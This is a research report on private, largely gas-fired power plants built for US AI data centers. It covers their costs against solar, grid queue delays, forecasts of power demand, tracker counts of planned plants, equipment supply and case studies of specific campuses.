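The fastest gas equipment can be deployed much sooner than anything in the model. Pandey and colleagues report that xAI rented truck-mounted turbines for its first Memphis site, which let it skip the wait for new ones. According to Thomas, the site had first power about four months after work began. Rental turbines are scarce, but a developer that can find them gets power more than a year and a half sooner than it would from a solar farm.

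Off-grid solar is also unproven. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, argues for the approach but knew of no data center that ran on it. The proposed system gets 90 percent of its electricity from solar and 10 percent from gas, so it needs fewer batteries. A site using 500 MW around the clock would need about 5 million panels on 19.7 square miles, slightly less than the area of Manhattan, while gas generation for the same site would take up 0.04 square miles. Reinhardt adds that the software to run such a system reliably does not exist yet, and that data center operators, who are used to steady power from a utility, will want very strong evidence before they rely on weather-dependent power.

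The DC design that is cheapest in the model is even less proven. Newkirk and colleagues note that some of its safety equipment is not yet on the market and that nobody has tested the whole system above 100 MW. Few companies would want to go first, because failure would leave them with tens of billions of dollars of chips and no power, while success would save an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour over the AC version.

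Gas generators keep some of their value after the grid connection arrives, since they can replace the diesel generators a data center would otherwise buy for backup. Thomas also finds that developers who promise solar, wind or nuclear power almost always build gas first. Builders have been willing to pay more for alternatives where gas engines cause trouble with permits or neighbors. Pandey and colleagues put the cost of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about twice the price of engines. Oracle still chose up to 2.45 GW of them for a campus in New Mexico, partly because residents objected to the turbines it had planned.

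### Who the price of power excludes

Price alone shuts out few well-funded developers. The power plant adds about 13 percent to the $38 billion that a gigawatt data center needs up front, on the newer estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the plant cost twice as much, the developer would need another five or six months of rental income to cover the extra cost, and would still come out ahead if the plant started running two years before the grid connection was ready. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the projects blocked by the upfront cost are those of site developers who must pay deposits on equipment before they have a tenant, which is a financing problem.

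Solar also limits what the owners of scarce gas equipment or good gas sites can charge. At the Colorado site, DC solar costs 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour more than gas, or about $1 billion a year for a data center that draws a steady gigawatt. A developer that could not get engines would pay that premium, which is about a tenth of what the same gigawatt earns in rent, rather than accept a much higher price or wait several years. But this limit is weak until somebody shows that off-grid solar works at scale in two years.

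Gas power costs less per kilowatt-hour at larger sites. In Colorado, power from the cheapest gas plant costs 20.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site with 24,000 chips, 17.3 cents for 100,000 and 14.3 cents for 500,000. Small plants cost more per kilowatt to build and use less efficient turbines. Solar power costs almost the same at any size, so in eastern Colorado the two cost the same at about 30 MW, and gas is cheaper above that.

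This advantage is small beside the value of the compute. The gap between the smallest and largest of those three sites adds about six cents to the cost of a chip-hour that rents for $2.40. When Newkirk and colleagues include lost compute, the advantage disappears, with an adjusted cost of $1.19 per kilowatt-hour for the smallest site and $1.23 for the largest. Engines probably weaken the advantage further, because a 50 MW site can buy the same 4 MW machine as a 2 GW one. Frontier developers all build at a size where gas is cheap, so economies of scale in gas give them more of an advantage over smaller operators than over one another.

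The value of speed does differ between developers, because some earn more from a gigawatt than others. If early power is scarce and goes to the highest bidder, the developer with the most revenue per gigawatt can pay the most for it. On the newsletter's company-wide figures, getting a gigawatt six months sooner would bring Anthropic about $11 billion and OpenAI $6 billion. A newcomer with few customers would have to match those bids with its investors' money. xAI probably did so, since Holbrook and colleagues think it paid for its own power plant with equity.

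## Queue data and forecasts: how scarce grid power is

A private plant is worth its extra cost only to a developer that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Power also has to be the developer's binding constraint, meaning that it has enough chips, buildings and money to run more computers as soon as it gets more electricity.

### How long the waits are

The best-known figures are for power plants. The median plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Much of that time passes before construction starts. Among plants that signed interconnection agreements in 2023, the median time from first request to signing was 34.2 months.

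Data centers wait in a separate queue, so their delay may be longer or shorter than 55 months. The plants' delay still affects them, because a plant cannot supply the grid until it connects. In PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, the cost of reserving enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Works in Progress reports that the cost would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited in the queue for five years or more had been connected.

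The evidence on how long data centers wait for power comes from particular places. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. That is the longest wait in the most crowded location, and a typical wait is probably much shorter. The utility AEP Ohio once paused all new data center connections because its grid could not absorb the load, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The same article reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. A utility that approves a project today and has no transformer in stock may be unable to power it before 2030. The shortage is partly specific to the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that a group that toured China's AI hubs in 2025 found that people there took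 energy for granted.

### Why the queues overstate demand

In October 2025, developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to ERCOT's grid in Texas. By June 2026, ERCOT's large-load queue had reached 438 GW, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Two months later, the estimate was 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The record demand on that grid, set in July 2026, is 91.1 GW.

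Developers will not build projects that need five times the state's peak demand. The total counts a project more than once when its developer is weighing several sites, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026). Developers also file more speculative requests when waits are longer and connection costs are harder to predict, and those requests lengthen the queue further. Howland's *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November 2026 that speculation had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas. Vistra sells electricity, so Burke had little reason to play demand down.

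Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests for about 312 GW at the end of September, 293 GW of it for data centers. The record demand on its lines is 33.3 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that Oncor put forward 45 GW, about a seventh of its queue, when Texas began sorting large customers before studying their requests. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW of that as base load, including 10 GW that already had power, and the other 21 GW as load it still had to study.

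Those classifications depend on an audit due in December 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered it in August and paused new data center connections in the meantime. Developers must disclose their projects' ownership, finances, water use and effects on nearby communities, or they may lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW. That is about a tenth of what developers had requested.

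Forecasts also differ on how much of the planned data center capacity will ever run. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned power, so 25 percent of the planned power will be in use. That is probably too low, since a site that misses its target would still use some electricity. Goldman Sachs expects 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026). These forecasts measure different things, and only the estimate for power plants is a historical record.

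| Starting total | Outcome | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect power plants and storage, 2000–2020 | Built | 13% | Nexithon Technologies, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| Planned power at proposed data centers above 100 MW | In use | 25% | Uptime Institute |
| Announced US data center capacity | Built | About 35% | EconoTimes |
| Data center capacity planned for the next few years | Online | 50–60% | Martucci, citing Goldman Sachs |

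Even the lowest share, 13 percent of 474 GW, is 62 GW, or two thirds of the highest demand Texas has ever had. Speculative requests also delay real ones, because engineers have to study both. A developer with money, chips and a customer can therefore wait a long time in a queue made up mostly of projects nobody will build.

### What forecasters expected, and what has happened

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, forecast that the largest AI training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW each. Their white paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), starts from the growth of training compute and divides out the two trends that reduce the power it needs:

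Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute had been growing 4 to 5 times a year. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, and Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year, which spreads the same work over more days. Dividing compute growth of 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and 1.15 for run length gives power growth of about 2.8 times a year for the largest run, within the published range of 2.2 to 2.9. At 2.2, a run that drew 100 MW in 2025 would be followed by one of about 5 GW in 2030. The forecasters did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they warned that the upper end might not be feasible.

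The largest sites have grown at about the forecast rate so far. In August 2024 the record for a single site was 237 MW, at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska. By June 2026 it was 946 MW, at Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The estimate uses only six records, and the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 13 months.

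Epoch AI also identified five expansions that would set new records by mid-2028. The two due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, and New Carlisle has since reached the first of them. The three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend would imply. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Based on a line fitted through the planned sites, power doubles only every 20 months, although Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. Even at that pace, a single site would pass 4 GW in late 2029, so the low end of the 2030 forecast would still be possible if one training run used a whole campus.

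National forecasts are harder to check because nobody directly measures how much power AI uses. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that the US AI industry would need 50 GW by 2028. Epoch AI and EPRI thought it could plausibly need more than 50 GW by 2030, up from an estimated 5 GW. A few months later, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. If the United States has half of those chips, as the white paper assumed, its share would already need about 15 GW. Epoch AI also projected that US capacity would reach 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so the 2030 forecast looks cautious. Anthropic's forecast would require US capacity to roughly double again in 2028.

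The 30 GW estimate cannot show whether power is short, because it counts a chip in a warehouse the same as one that is running. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling.

Construction forecasts are based on buildings instead, and they differ by a factor of two. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect developers to add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner had called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Ontiveros and colleagues reply that 40 campuses due in 2027 and already in an advanced stage of construction total more than 24 GW, which almost reaches Gerstner's figure before hundreds of smaller sites are added. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, but Goldman Sachs expects growth on a similar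 scale and thinks another 52 GW could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

None of these forecasts can show that grid power is what limits developers. A demand forecast estimates how much electricity developers would use if they could get it. A construction forecast already accounts for the shortage, because analysts leave out sites they expect to fail. If the total turns out low, the grid may have been too slow or customers may have lost interest, and a high total may include power from private plants that made up the difference. A more useful question is which input developers run out of first.

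### Whether power is the bottleneck

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the most binding constraint on American computing. Its most direct evidence is that hyperscalers could not get enough power for the chips they already owned. Nadella similarly said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in, but he was complaining about a lack of finished buildings with power, so slow construction was part of the problem.

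CSIS concludes that the US has almost no spare power capacity, even though the nameplate capacity of its power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. Grid operators plan around effective capacity, the output they can count on when demand peaks. PJM counts nuclear plants at 95 percent of nameplate capacity, coal at 84 percent, gas at 78 percent, onshore wind at 34 percent and solar at 13 percent. At those rates, replacing 10 GW of coal takes about 65 GW of solar. Utilities have closed coal plants and built wind and solar, so effective capacity has stagnated and may have fallen. CSIS also concludes that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region.

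Works in Progress argues that the shortage is of grid connections, and the amount of proposed generation supports this. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 2,061 GW of plants and storage waiting to connect, more than one and a half times total US capacity. But much of it would do little to meet peak demand. According to CSIS, the Texas queue in January 2025 contained 153 GW of solar and 165 GW of storage but only 28 GW of gas. By PJM's measure, that solar would count for about 20 GW toward the peak. Faster connections would help, but much less than the size of the queue suggests.

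The two sides mostly agree about the facts but differ over whether a new data center must have grid power on the hottest afternoon. Works in Progress notes that 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024, but the grid could still have had nothing to spare on that afternoon.

Epoch AI disagrees with CSIS in a different way. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 essay by Ho, Edelman and colleagues arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's version of the argument counts on-site gas turbines as supply, while CSIS focuses mainly on how quickly utilities and the grid can deliver power. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on who can get turbines.

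Late projects are weaker evidence of a power shortage than they seem. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a lack of power hardware. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported a similar share in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. But Martucci also lists local opposition and a shortage of skilled labor among the causes, and a private power plant would solve neither. Meanwhile, Goldman Sachs estimates that US data center capacity grew by nearly 30 percent in the first eleven months of 2026.

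Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could replace power as the main constraint in 2027–28. A developer with a private plant but no chips would then have little advantage. Holbrook and colleagues expect the grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, but both forecasts could be right, because enough private generation could make chips the scarcer input even with a full grid. The evidence that power is the limiting factor is therefore good for 2025 and 2026 in crowded places such as Northern Virginia, but much less certain for the country as a whole after that.

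### Cutting use at peak hours

Grid engineers size lines and plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data center that stops drawing power in those hours can use capacity that sits idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated that grids covering most of the United States could take on 76 GW of new load if it disconnected for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time.

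Interruptions would cost the developer little compared with a delay. At the H100 rental rate that Newkirk and colleagues use, a gigawatt site that shut down completely for 22 hours would lose about $40 million of computing, while a year's delay costs about $5 billion even on the Carnegie Endowment's low estimate. The site may not have to shut down at all, because Works in Progress expects each interruption to last a few hours at most, which batteries can cover. It cites an estimate of $1,300 per kilowatt for four-hour batteries, or $1.3 billion for a gigawatt, about a quarter of the price of a private plant. Diesel backup generators could also cover the interruptions, but only until they reached pollution limits.

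The 76 GW is a regional total, so it doesn't show whether the lines near a particular site have room. At the pace Goldman Sachs expects for 2028, data centers would use it up in about a year and a half. Developers also depend on grid operators to offer the arrangement, which is a form of non-firm service. Works in Progress argues that a data center can have at most two of three things: large size, a quick connection and firm power.

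Flexible connections could limit concentration because they need no turbines, gas pipeline or air permit for a power plant, and any developer that can buy a gigawatt of chips can afford the batteries. If grid operators adopted these connections widely, companies without private plants would lose much less time.

### Training across many sites

A developer can also avoid asking for so much power in one place. In October 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI described a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. In the simplest form of such training, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange their changes to the model over long-distance fiber, combine them, and continue training from the combined version. The difficulty is sending the changes quickly enough to keep the chips busy.

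Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Much other AI work doesn't need a giant site. In 2025, AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and running models for users, which can easily be done in many places.

Dividing the run among a dozen sites reduces the power each one needs to about 830 MW on average and leaves the total unchanged. Each site would still be as large as OpenAI's Abilene campus is today and would need its own grid connection. But developers could choose places where the grid has spare capacity, and one delayed connection would hold up only a twelfth of the total. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they divide runs this way. Dividing runs would favor companies with campuses in many regions, and developers that can rent from them, whether or not they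 own power plants.

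## Counts of private power plants: planned, ordered and running

Developers who do not want to wait for a grid connection have announced more than 100 GW of private power plants in the United States, of which about 5 GW was running in October 2026. Published totals range from 75 GW to 189 GW, mostly because the organizations that track these plants count different things.

### What each tracker counts

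The most detailed count comes from Cleanview, a research firm founded by Michael Thomas. It searches air permits, company filings and utility filings for behind-the-meter plants, then checks satellite images for signs of construction. Its first report, in February 2026, listed 46 data centers with 56 GW of planned generation and found equipment deals for about two thirds of the projects. By June the list had grown to 59 data centers and about 90 GW. Thomas found that 60 percent of that capacity was only announced or in early planning, and 36 percent had permits. Only 2 GW was running, and 1.1 GW was under construction.

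Cleanview replaced its periodic reports with a daily tracker in October because announcements were coming so quickly. Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that the tracker covered more than 100 plants and recorded the status of every generating unit. *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, put the October total at 115 GW and gave Cleanview's figures as 4.9 GW running and 15.8 GW under construction.

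The 15.8 GW construction figure is probably not comparable with June's. It is 14 times as large, but Thomas wrote in October that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Cleanview also calculated in June that campuses with any visible construction could add 7.8 GW in 2027, although some of them had no generators on site yet. The 15.8 GW may include similar campuses.

BloombergNEF tracks on-site gas power for data centers using permits, news reports and company announcements. In March it found 2 GW running and 114 GW planned worldwide, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Day and Chediak (2026) reported in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that BloombergNEF's list of proposed US plants had reached 99 by August, with a capacity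 of 126 GW, but cautioned that the list includes some phantom projects.

The Environmental Integrity Project, a pollution watchdog, counts proposed gas plants that would supply data centers directly rather than through the public grid. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists 74, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. By the end of April, the developers of 43 of these plants (58 percent) had not applied for an air permit. That share of plants is close to the share of capacity that Cleanview found existed only on paper.

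The largest total comes from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, which counts US gas plants of 50 MW or more meant mainly for data centers, whether or not they are behind the meter. Martos (2026) put this total at 189 GW in the middle of the year, about double the figure six months earlier. Nearly a quarter of the projects had no start year, and more than half had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Only 16.9 GW was under construction, about 1 GW more than in Cleanview's count, although the overall total was 74 GW higher than Cleanview's.

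SemiAnalysis counts equipment orders rather than announcements. Holbrook and colleagues track 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter AI data centers, and buyers placed about 20 GW of that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) report that S&P Global tracks 130 North American projects with plans for on-site generation. The total for those projects, 186 GW, is the capacity of the data centers rather than of their power plants, and some sites would get only part of their electricity from their own plants.

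| Tracker | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | September | Equipment on binding order for behind-the-meter AI data centers | 75 GW |
| Cleanview | October | Behind-the-meter gas plants at US data centers, including those already running | 115 GW |
| BloombergNEF | August | Proposed on-site gas plants in the US | 126 GW |
| Environmental Integrity Project | April | Proposed US gas plants that bypass the public grid | 143 GW |
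| S&P Global | March | Size of North American data centers that plan on-site power | 186 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor | June | Proposed US gas plants of 50 MW or more, behind the meter or dedicated to data centers | 189 GW |

The figures for running plants also agree better than they seem to. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of US data center capacity, measured as IT capacity, to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. Cleanview counts generators instead and gets 4.9 GW. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, close to the ratio of 1.5 at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County.

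Finding one large site can raise any of these totals sharply. In August, when Cleanview's count stood at 97 GW, its latest addition was a 7.5 GW plant for Amazon in Texas, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Trackers can also miss plants. In October, Thomas said that one of the country's largest running private plants, at Novva's data center in West Jordan, had received almost no media attention.

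### How many will get built

Developers have historically proposed far more power plants than they finished. Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* found that 31 percent of the gas plants proposed in the United States between 2000 and 2023 reached commercial operation. The rate was 28 percent in the Southeast and 18 percent in the West.

Those are shares of projects, and the share of capacity is much lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) reports both shares for gas plants whose developers asked to join the grid between 2000 and 2019. By the end of 2024, 30 percent of the projects had come online but only 17 percent of the capacity, so the larger plants must have failed more often. The capacity rate is better for estimating from a total in gigawatts, particularly here, because the ten largest plants on Bird and colleagues' list account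 for half of its 143 GW.

Seventeen percent of Cleanview's 115 GW is about 20 GW, and 30 percent is about 35 GW. Thomas expects 20 to 25 percent of all gas capacity now proposed in the United States to run eventually, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). At that rate, 23 to 29 GW of the 115 GW would run.

The record of grid-connected projects is an imperfect guide to how many private plants will be built. Private plants can start without a grid connection, so they avoid the long studies and upgrade bills that have caused many developers to leave the connection queue. But an off-grid plant depends on one data center because it can't sell its power to anyone else. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Texas project whose developer reported that construction was under way, although satellite images showed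 no noticeable work for months. Without a tenant, the developer could not raise the money.

Permits are weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas that got its air permit in less than a month for a fee of $900. Fuel contracts can be stronger evidence. Bird and colleagues list the Nexus campus in Hubbard, Texas, at 7.2 GW, but it has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW.

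Equipment orders are stronger evidence than plans, though some buyers with firm orders have since abandoned their projects. The closest historical comparison may be plants with signed interconnection agreements, a late and often expensive commitment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that 42 percent of the capacity with agreements signed between 2000 and 2021 was running by the end of 2024. If the same share of the 75 GW on order were completed, about 32 GW would run.

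S&P Global reaches a similar figure by forecasting demand. It expects on-site power to serve 22 to 32 GW of data center load by 2030, according to DiChristopher and Staines. Plants need spare units, so serving that load would take more than 22 to 32 GW of generators.

Based on history, the range is therefore about 20 to 35 GW, and the upper half looks more likely. The plants that Cleanview lists as running or under construction already total 20.7 GW, so the bottom of the range would require nearly every other project to fail. In June, Cleanview forecast that 2.8 to 3.2 GW would be running by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Its October count of 4.9 GW is above the first forecast and just below the low end of the second, though some of the increase may come from plants it had missed.

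At the Shackelford ratio, 20 to 35 GW of generators would run roughly 13 to 23 GW of computers. That would be enough for a dozen or more 1 GW campuses, a large number for an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. But S&P Global expects on-site power to serve only 26 percent of the new data center capacity in North America through 2030, so the grid would supply most of the rest.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

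The most efficient gas plants use turbines of roughly 400 MW and recover their waste heat to make more electricity, a design called combined cycle. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, control about 80 percent of the market for these turbines. Utilities want them too. According to S&P Global, turbine orders in 2025 were the highest since 2000. Holbrook and colleagues report that the manufacturers have no open delivery slots until after 2030. In June, Thomas found only one private project that planned to use turbines of this size.

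A developer can buy another customer's delivery slot and get equipment within a couple of years instead of about five. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, the buyer paid 16 percent above the factory price, or 46 percent once all costs were included. Even if a 46 percent premium applied to the whole $5 billion cost of a one-gigawatt power plant, it would add $2.3 billion, or two to three months of rental income under large contracts.

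Most developers have gone to smaller machines instead. Martos reports that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW, nearly a quarter of the total. Utilities buy few of these engines, so AI companies face less competition for them. Bird and colleagues' figures imply that engines burn about 19 percent more gas per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, while simple turbines without heat recovery burn 40 percent more.

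Some of the substitutes are unusual. ProEnergy rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s into 50 MW generators. Crusoe, a data center developer that works with OpenAI, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Crusoe had already bought all the turbines it could get, according to Cully Cavness, its co-founder and president. Fuel cells cause less air pollution, but Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, could make only about 1 GW a year in mid-2026. It planned to double that by December, but even at that rate its existing orders of 3.8 GW would take almost two years to fill.

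Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at Shackelford, plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. In February, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that world supply of gas turbines and close substitutes would grow by more than 80 percent by 2030, to over 125 GW a year. Latitude Media reported that Jefferies expected buyers to have booked over 90 percent of large turbines for 2028 and 70 percent for 2029, but only about 65 percent of the smaller on-site equipment for 2028 and 33 percent for 2029. The spare capacity has probably shrunk since, given the 20 GW of orders in the second quarter.

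### Whether more equipment widens access

The rise from 12 to 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders suggests that buyers have more choice, but the newcomers are still small in the projects closest to completion. Cleanview added up the equipment that had permits or was already in place in June and found that five companies supplied 94 percent of it:

| Manufacturer | Main equipment | Share |
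|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Engines and small turbines | 33% |
| GE Vernova | Turbines derived from jet and ship engines | 32% |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | 14% |
| INNIO Jenbacher | Engines | 11% |
| ProEnergy | Rebuilt aircraft engines | 4% |

Both findings can be right, since newer suppliers may have orders for projects that do not have permits yet. Some of the largest engine orders are for Caterpillar engines of about 2 MW each, which nobody has run in the thousands that projects in West Virginia and Utah would need.

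For a developer trying to enter the market, it matters more whether rivals have already reserved the equipment. Holbrook and colleagues find speculative orders, in which buyers put deposits on turbines without having a data center to use them. But these speculators want to resell, so the turbines end up with whoever pays most. Microsoft has signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity this year, a small part of the 75 GW on order. Thomas reported that Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of behind-the-meter gas power in June to one of the largest by October, which would have been difficult if earlier buyers had taken most of the supply.

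These records cover only companies that succeeded in getting equipment, so they cannot show how many gave up. Companies with weak credit are the most likely to be missing. Independent developers must pay equipment deposits before they have a tenant, but Holbrook and colleagues report that lenders want a tenant first and tenants want a credible schedule. A large company can solve this by signing a lease, but a new AI lab with little revenue might not satisfy the lenders. The wider choice of engines would make little difference to such a lab.

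Generators may also stop being the scarcest part. Jefferies expects shortages of transformers, switchgear and skilled workers, as do Holbrook and colleagues. SemiAnalysis estimates that the US data center industry will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027, and engine plants need many of the same electricians as the data centers they power. These shortages also affect grid-connected sites, so owning a power plant would give a company no clear advantage.

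### Which states the plants are in

Thomas found in June that five states held 83 percent of the planned behind-the-meter capacity. The plants on Bird and colleagues' list add up to the same share:

| State | Plants | Planned capacity | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 32 | 63.2 GW | 44% |
| West Virginia | 4 | 15.5 GW | 11% |
| Ohio | 10 | 14.0 GW | 10% |
| Pennsylvania | 7 | 13.7 GW | 10% |
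| Utah | 4 | 13.0 GW | 9% |

Texas leads in every count. Martos counts 77 GW there, or 41 percent of the national total. In August, Cleanview counted 97 GW, more than 40 of it in Texas. Developers go where gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get.

The order of the other states depends on a few large proposals. One 9.2 GW project makes up two thirds of Ohio's total, and one 9 GW project makes up more than two thirds of Utah's. Without the ten largest plants in the country, five states would still hold 72 percent of the capacity, but Wyoming and New Mexico would replace Ohio and Utah among them.

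The plants running in June were in different places and belonged to fewer companies. xAI's two sites near Memphis had 1.5 of the 2 GW. The rest was 360 MW at OpenAI's Abilene campus and 132 MW at a plant in Virginia owned by the data center company Vantage. Ohio had the most capacity under construction, with plants for Meta and the data center company EdgeConneX. West Virginia, Pennsylvania and Utah together had more than 40 GW of proposals, but Cleanview's June list showed no private data center plant operating in any of them.

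## Case records: who builds, owns and uses the off-grid campuses

In mid-2026, most of the private generation running at US data centers powered two xAI campuses, where one company built the power plant, the building and the computers. Other frontier developers buy private power from specialist suppliers, and several also rent the building and the chips. The table shows who owns each layer at the main campuses, based mostly on Holbrook and colleagues and on Thomas. A dash means the owner is uncertain.

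| Campus | On-site generation | Generators | Building | Chips | User of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 1.5 GW with Colossus 2 | xAI, some leased | xAI | xAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.5 GW with Colossus 1 | xAI, some leased | xAI | xAI | xAI and Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas | 360 MW | Crusoe | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Over 2.1 GW | VoltaGrid | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI |
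| New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW | Williams | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Armstrong County, Texas | 930 MW | Crusoe | Crusoe | Google | Google |
| Microsoft's Chevron project | 2.7 GW | Chevron | – | Microsoft | – |
| Anthropic's Texas campus | Over 1.5 GW | – | – | – | Anthropic |

### Campus by campus

xAI started quickly partly because it did not wait for a plant of its own. In June 2024 it brought mobile gas generators from VoltaGrid to Colossus 1, and the first chips were running by early September, about four months after site work began. For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought the site of an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. By May 2026 the two campuses had 1,498 MW of turbines, and the state had approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant at Southaven, where xAI had been running temporary turbines without an air permit. Thomas estimates that the first data center would have opened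 in 2031 if xAI had built it in Virginia and waited for the grid. That estimate uses the longest wait in the country, so xAI probably saved less time than that in Memphis.

OpenAI's Abilene campus uses private generation as bridge power. Crusoe, which develops the site, ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and had them ready in January 2026. They supply about a third of the power the campus needs at its current size, and they let OpenAI begin large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. Oracle supplies the chips and rents the compute to OpenAI.

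The Shackelford County campus is more fully off-grid. Vantage builds the data center, VoltaGrid installs the gas engines, and Oracle is again the intermediary between them and OpenAI. In October 2025, Oracle agreed to take 2.3 GW from VoltaGrid for its Texas data centers. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating imminently. OpenAI has committed more than $150 billion to Oracle for this campus and another in New Mexico that will also run on private power, but it owns neither plant.

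Meta owns its computers and buys the power. In New Albany, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants for Meta's campuses, due in service by the third quarter of 2026. Williams also has a 350 MW project for Meta elsewhere in the state. In El Paso, Texas, Meta worked with the local utility to hire Enchanted Rock, which will install 813 small generators totaling 366 MW. The generators will serve only Meta for five years, after which the utility may connect them to its own system to supply other customers.

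Google was slower than its rivals to accept on-site gas. Its first large project is Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, which will use turbines adapted from jet engines. As of mid-2026, Google had confirmed the partnership but had not publicly committed to buying the plant's output. Microsoft has gone further, with 2.7 GW from Chevron and more than 2 GW through data center leases with companies such as Crusoe. Microsoft also sells cloud computing to other AI companies, so it is unclear from its power contracts whose models will run on the electricity.

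Less is certain about Anthropic's campus in Texas. Holbrook and colleagues report that it will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation and that Google has promised to cover payments if Anthropic cannot. Thomas had earlier reported a rumored deal, not publicly confirmed, between Anthropic and the Nexus project in Hubbard, Texas. The two accounts may describe the same site.

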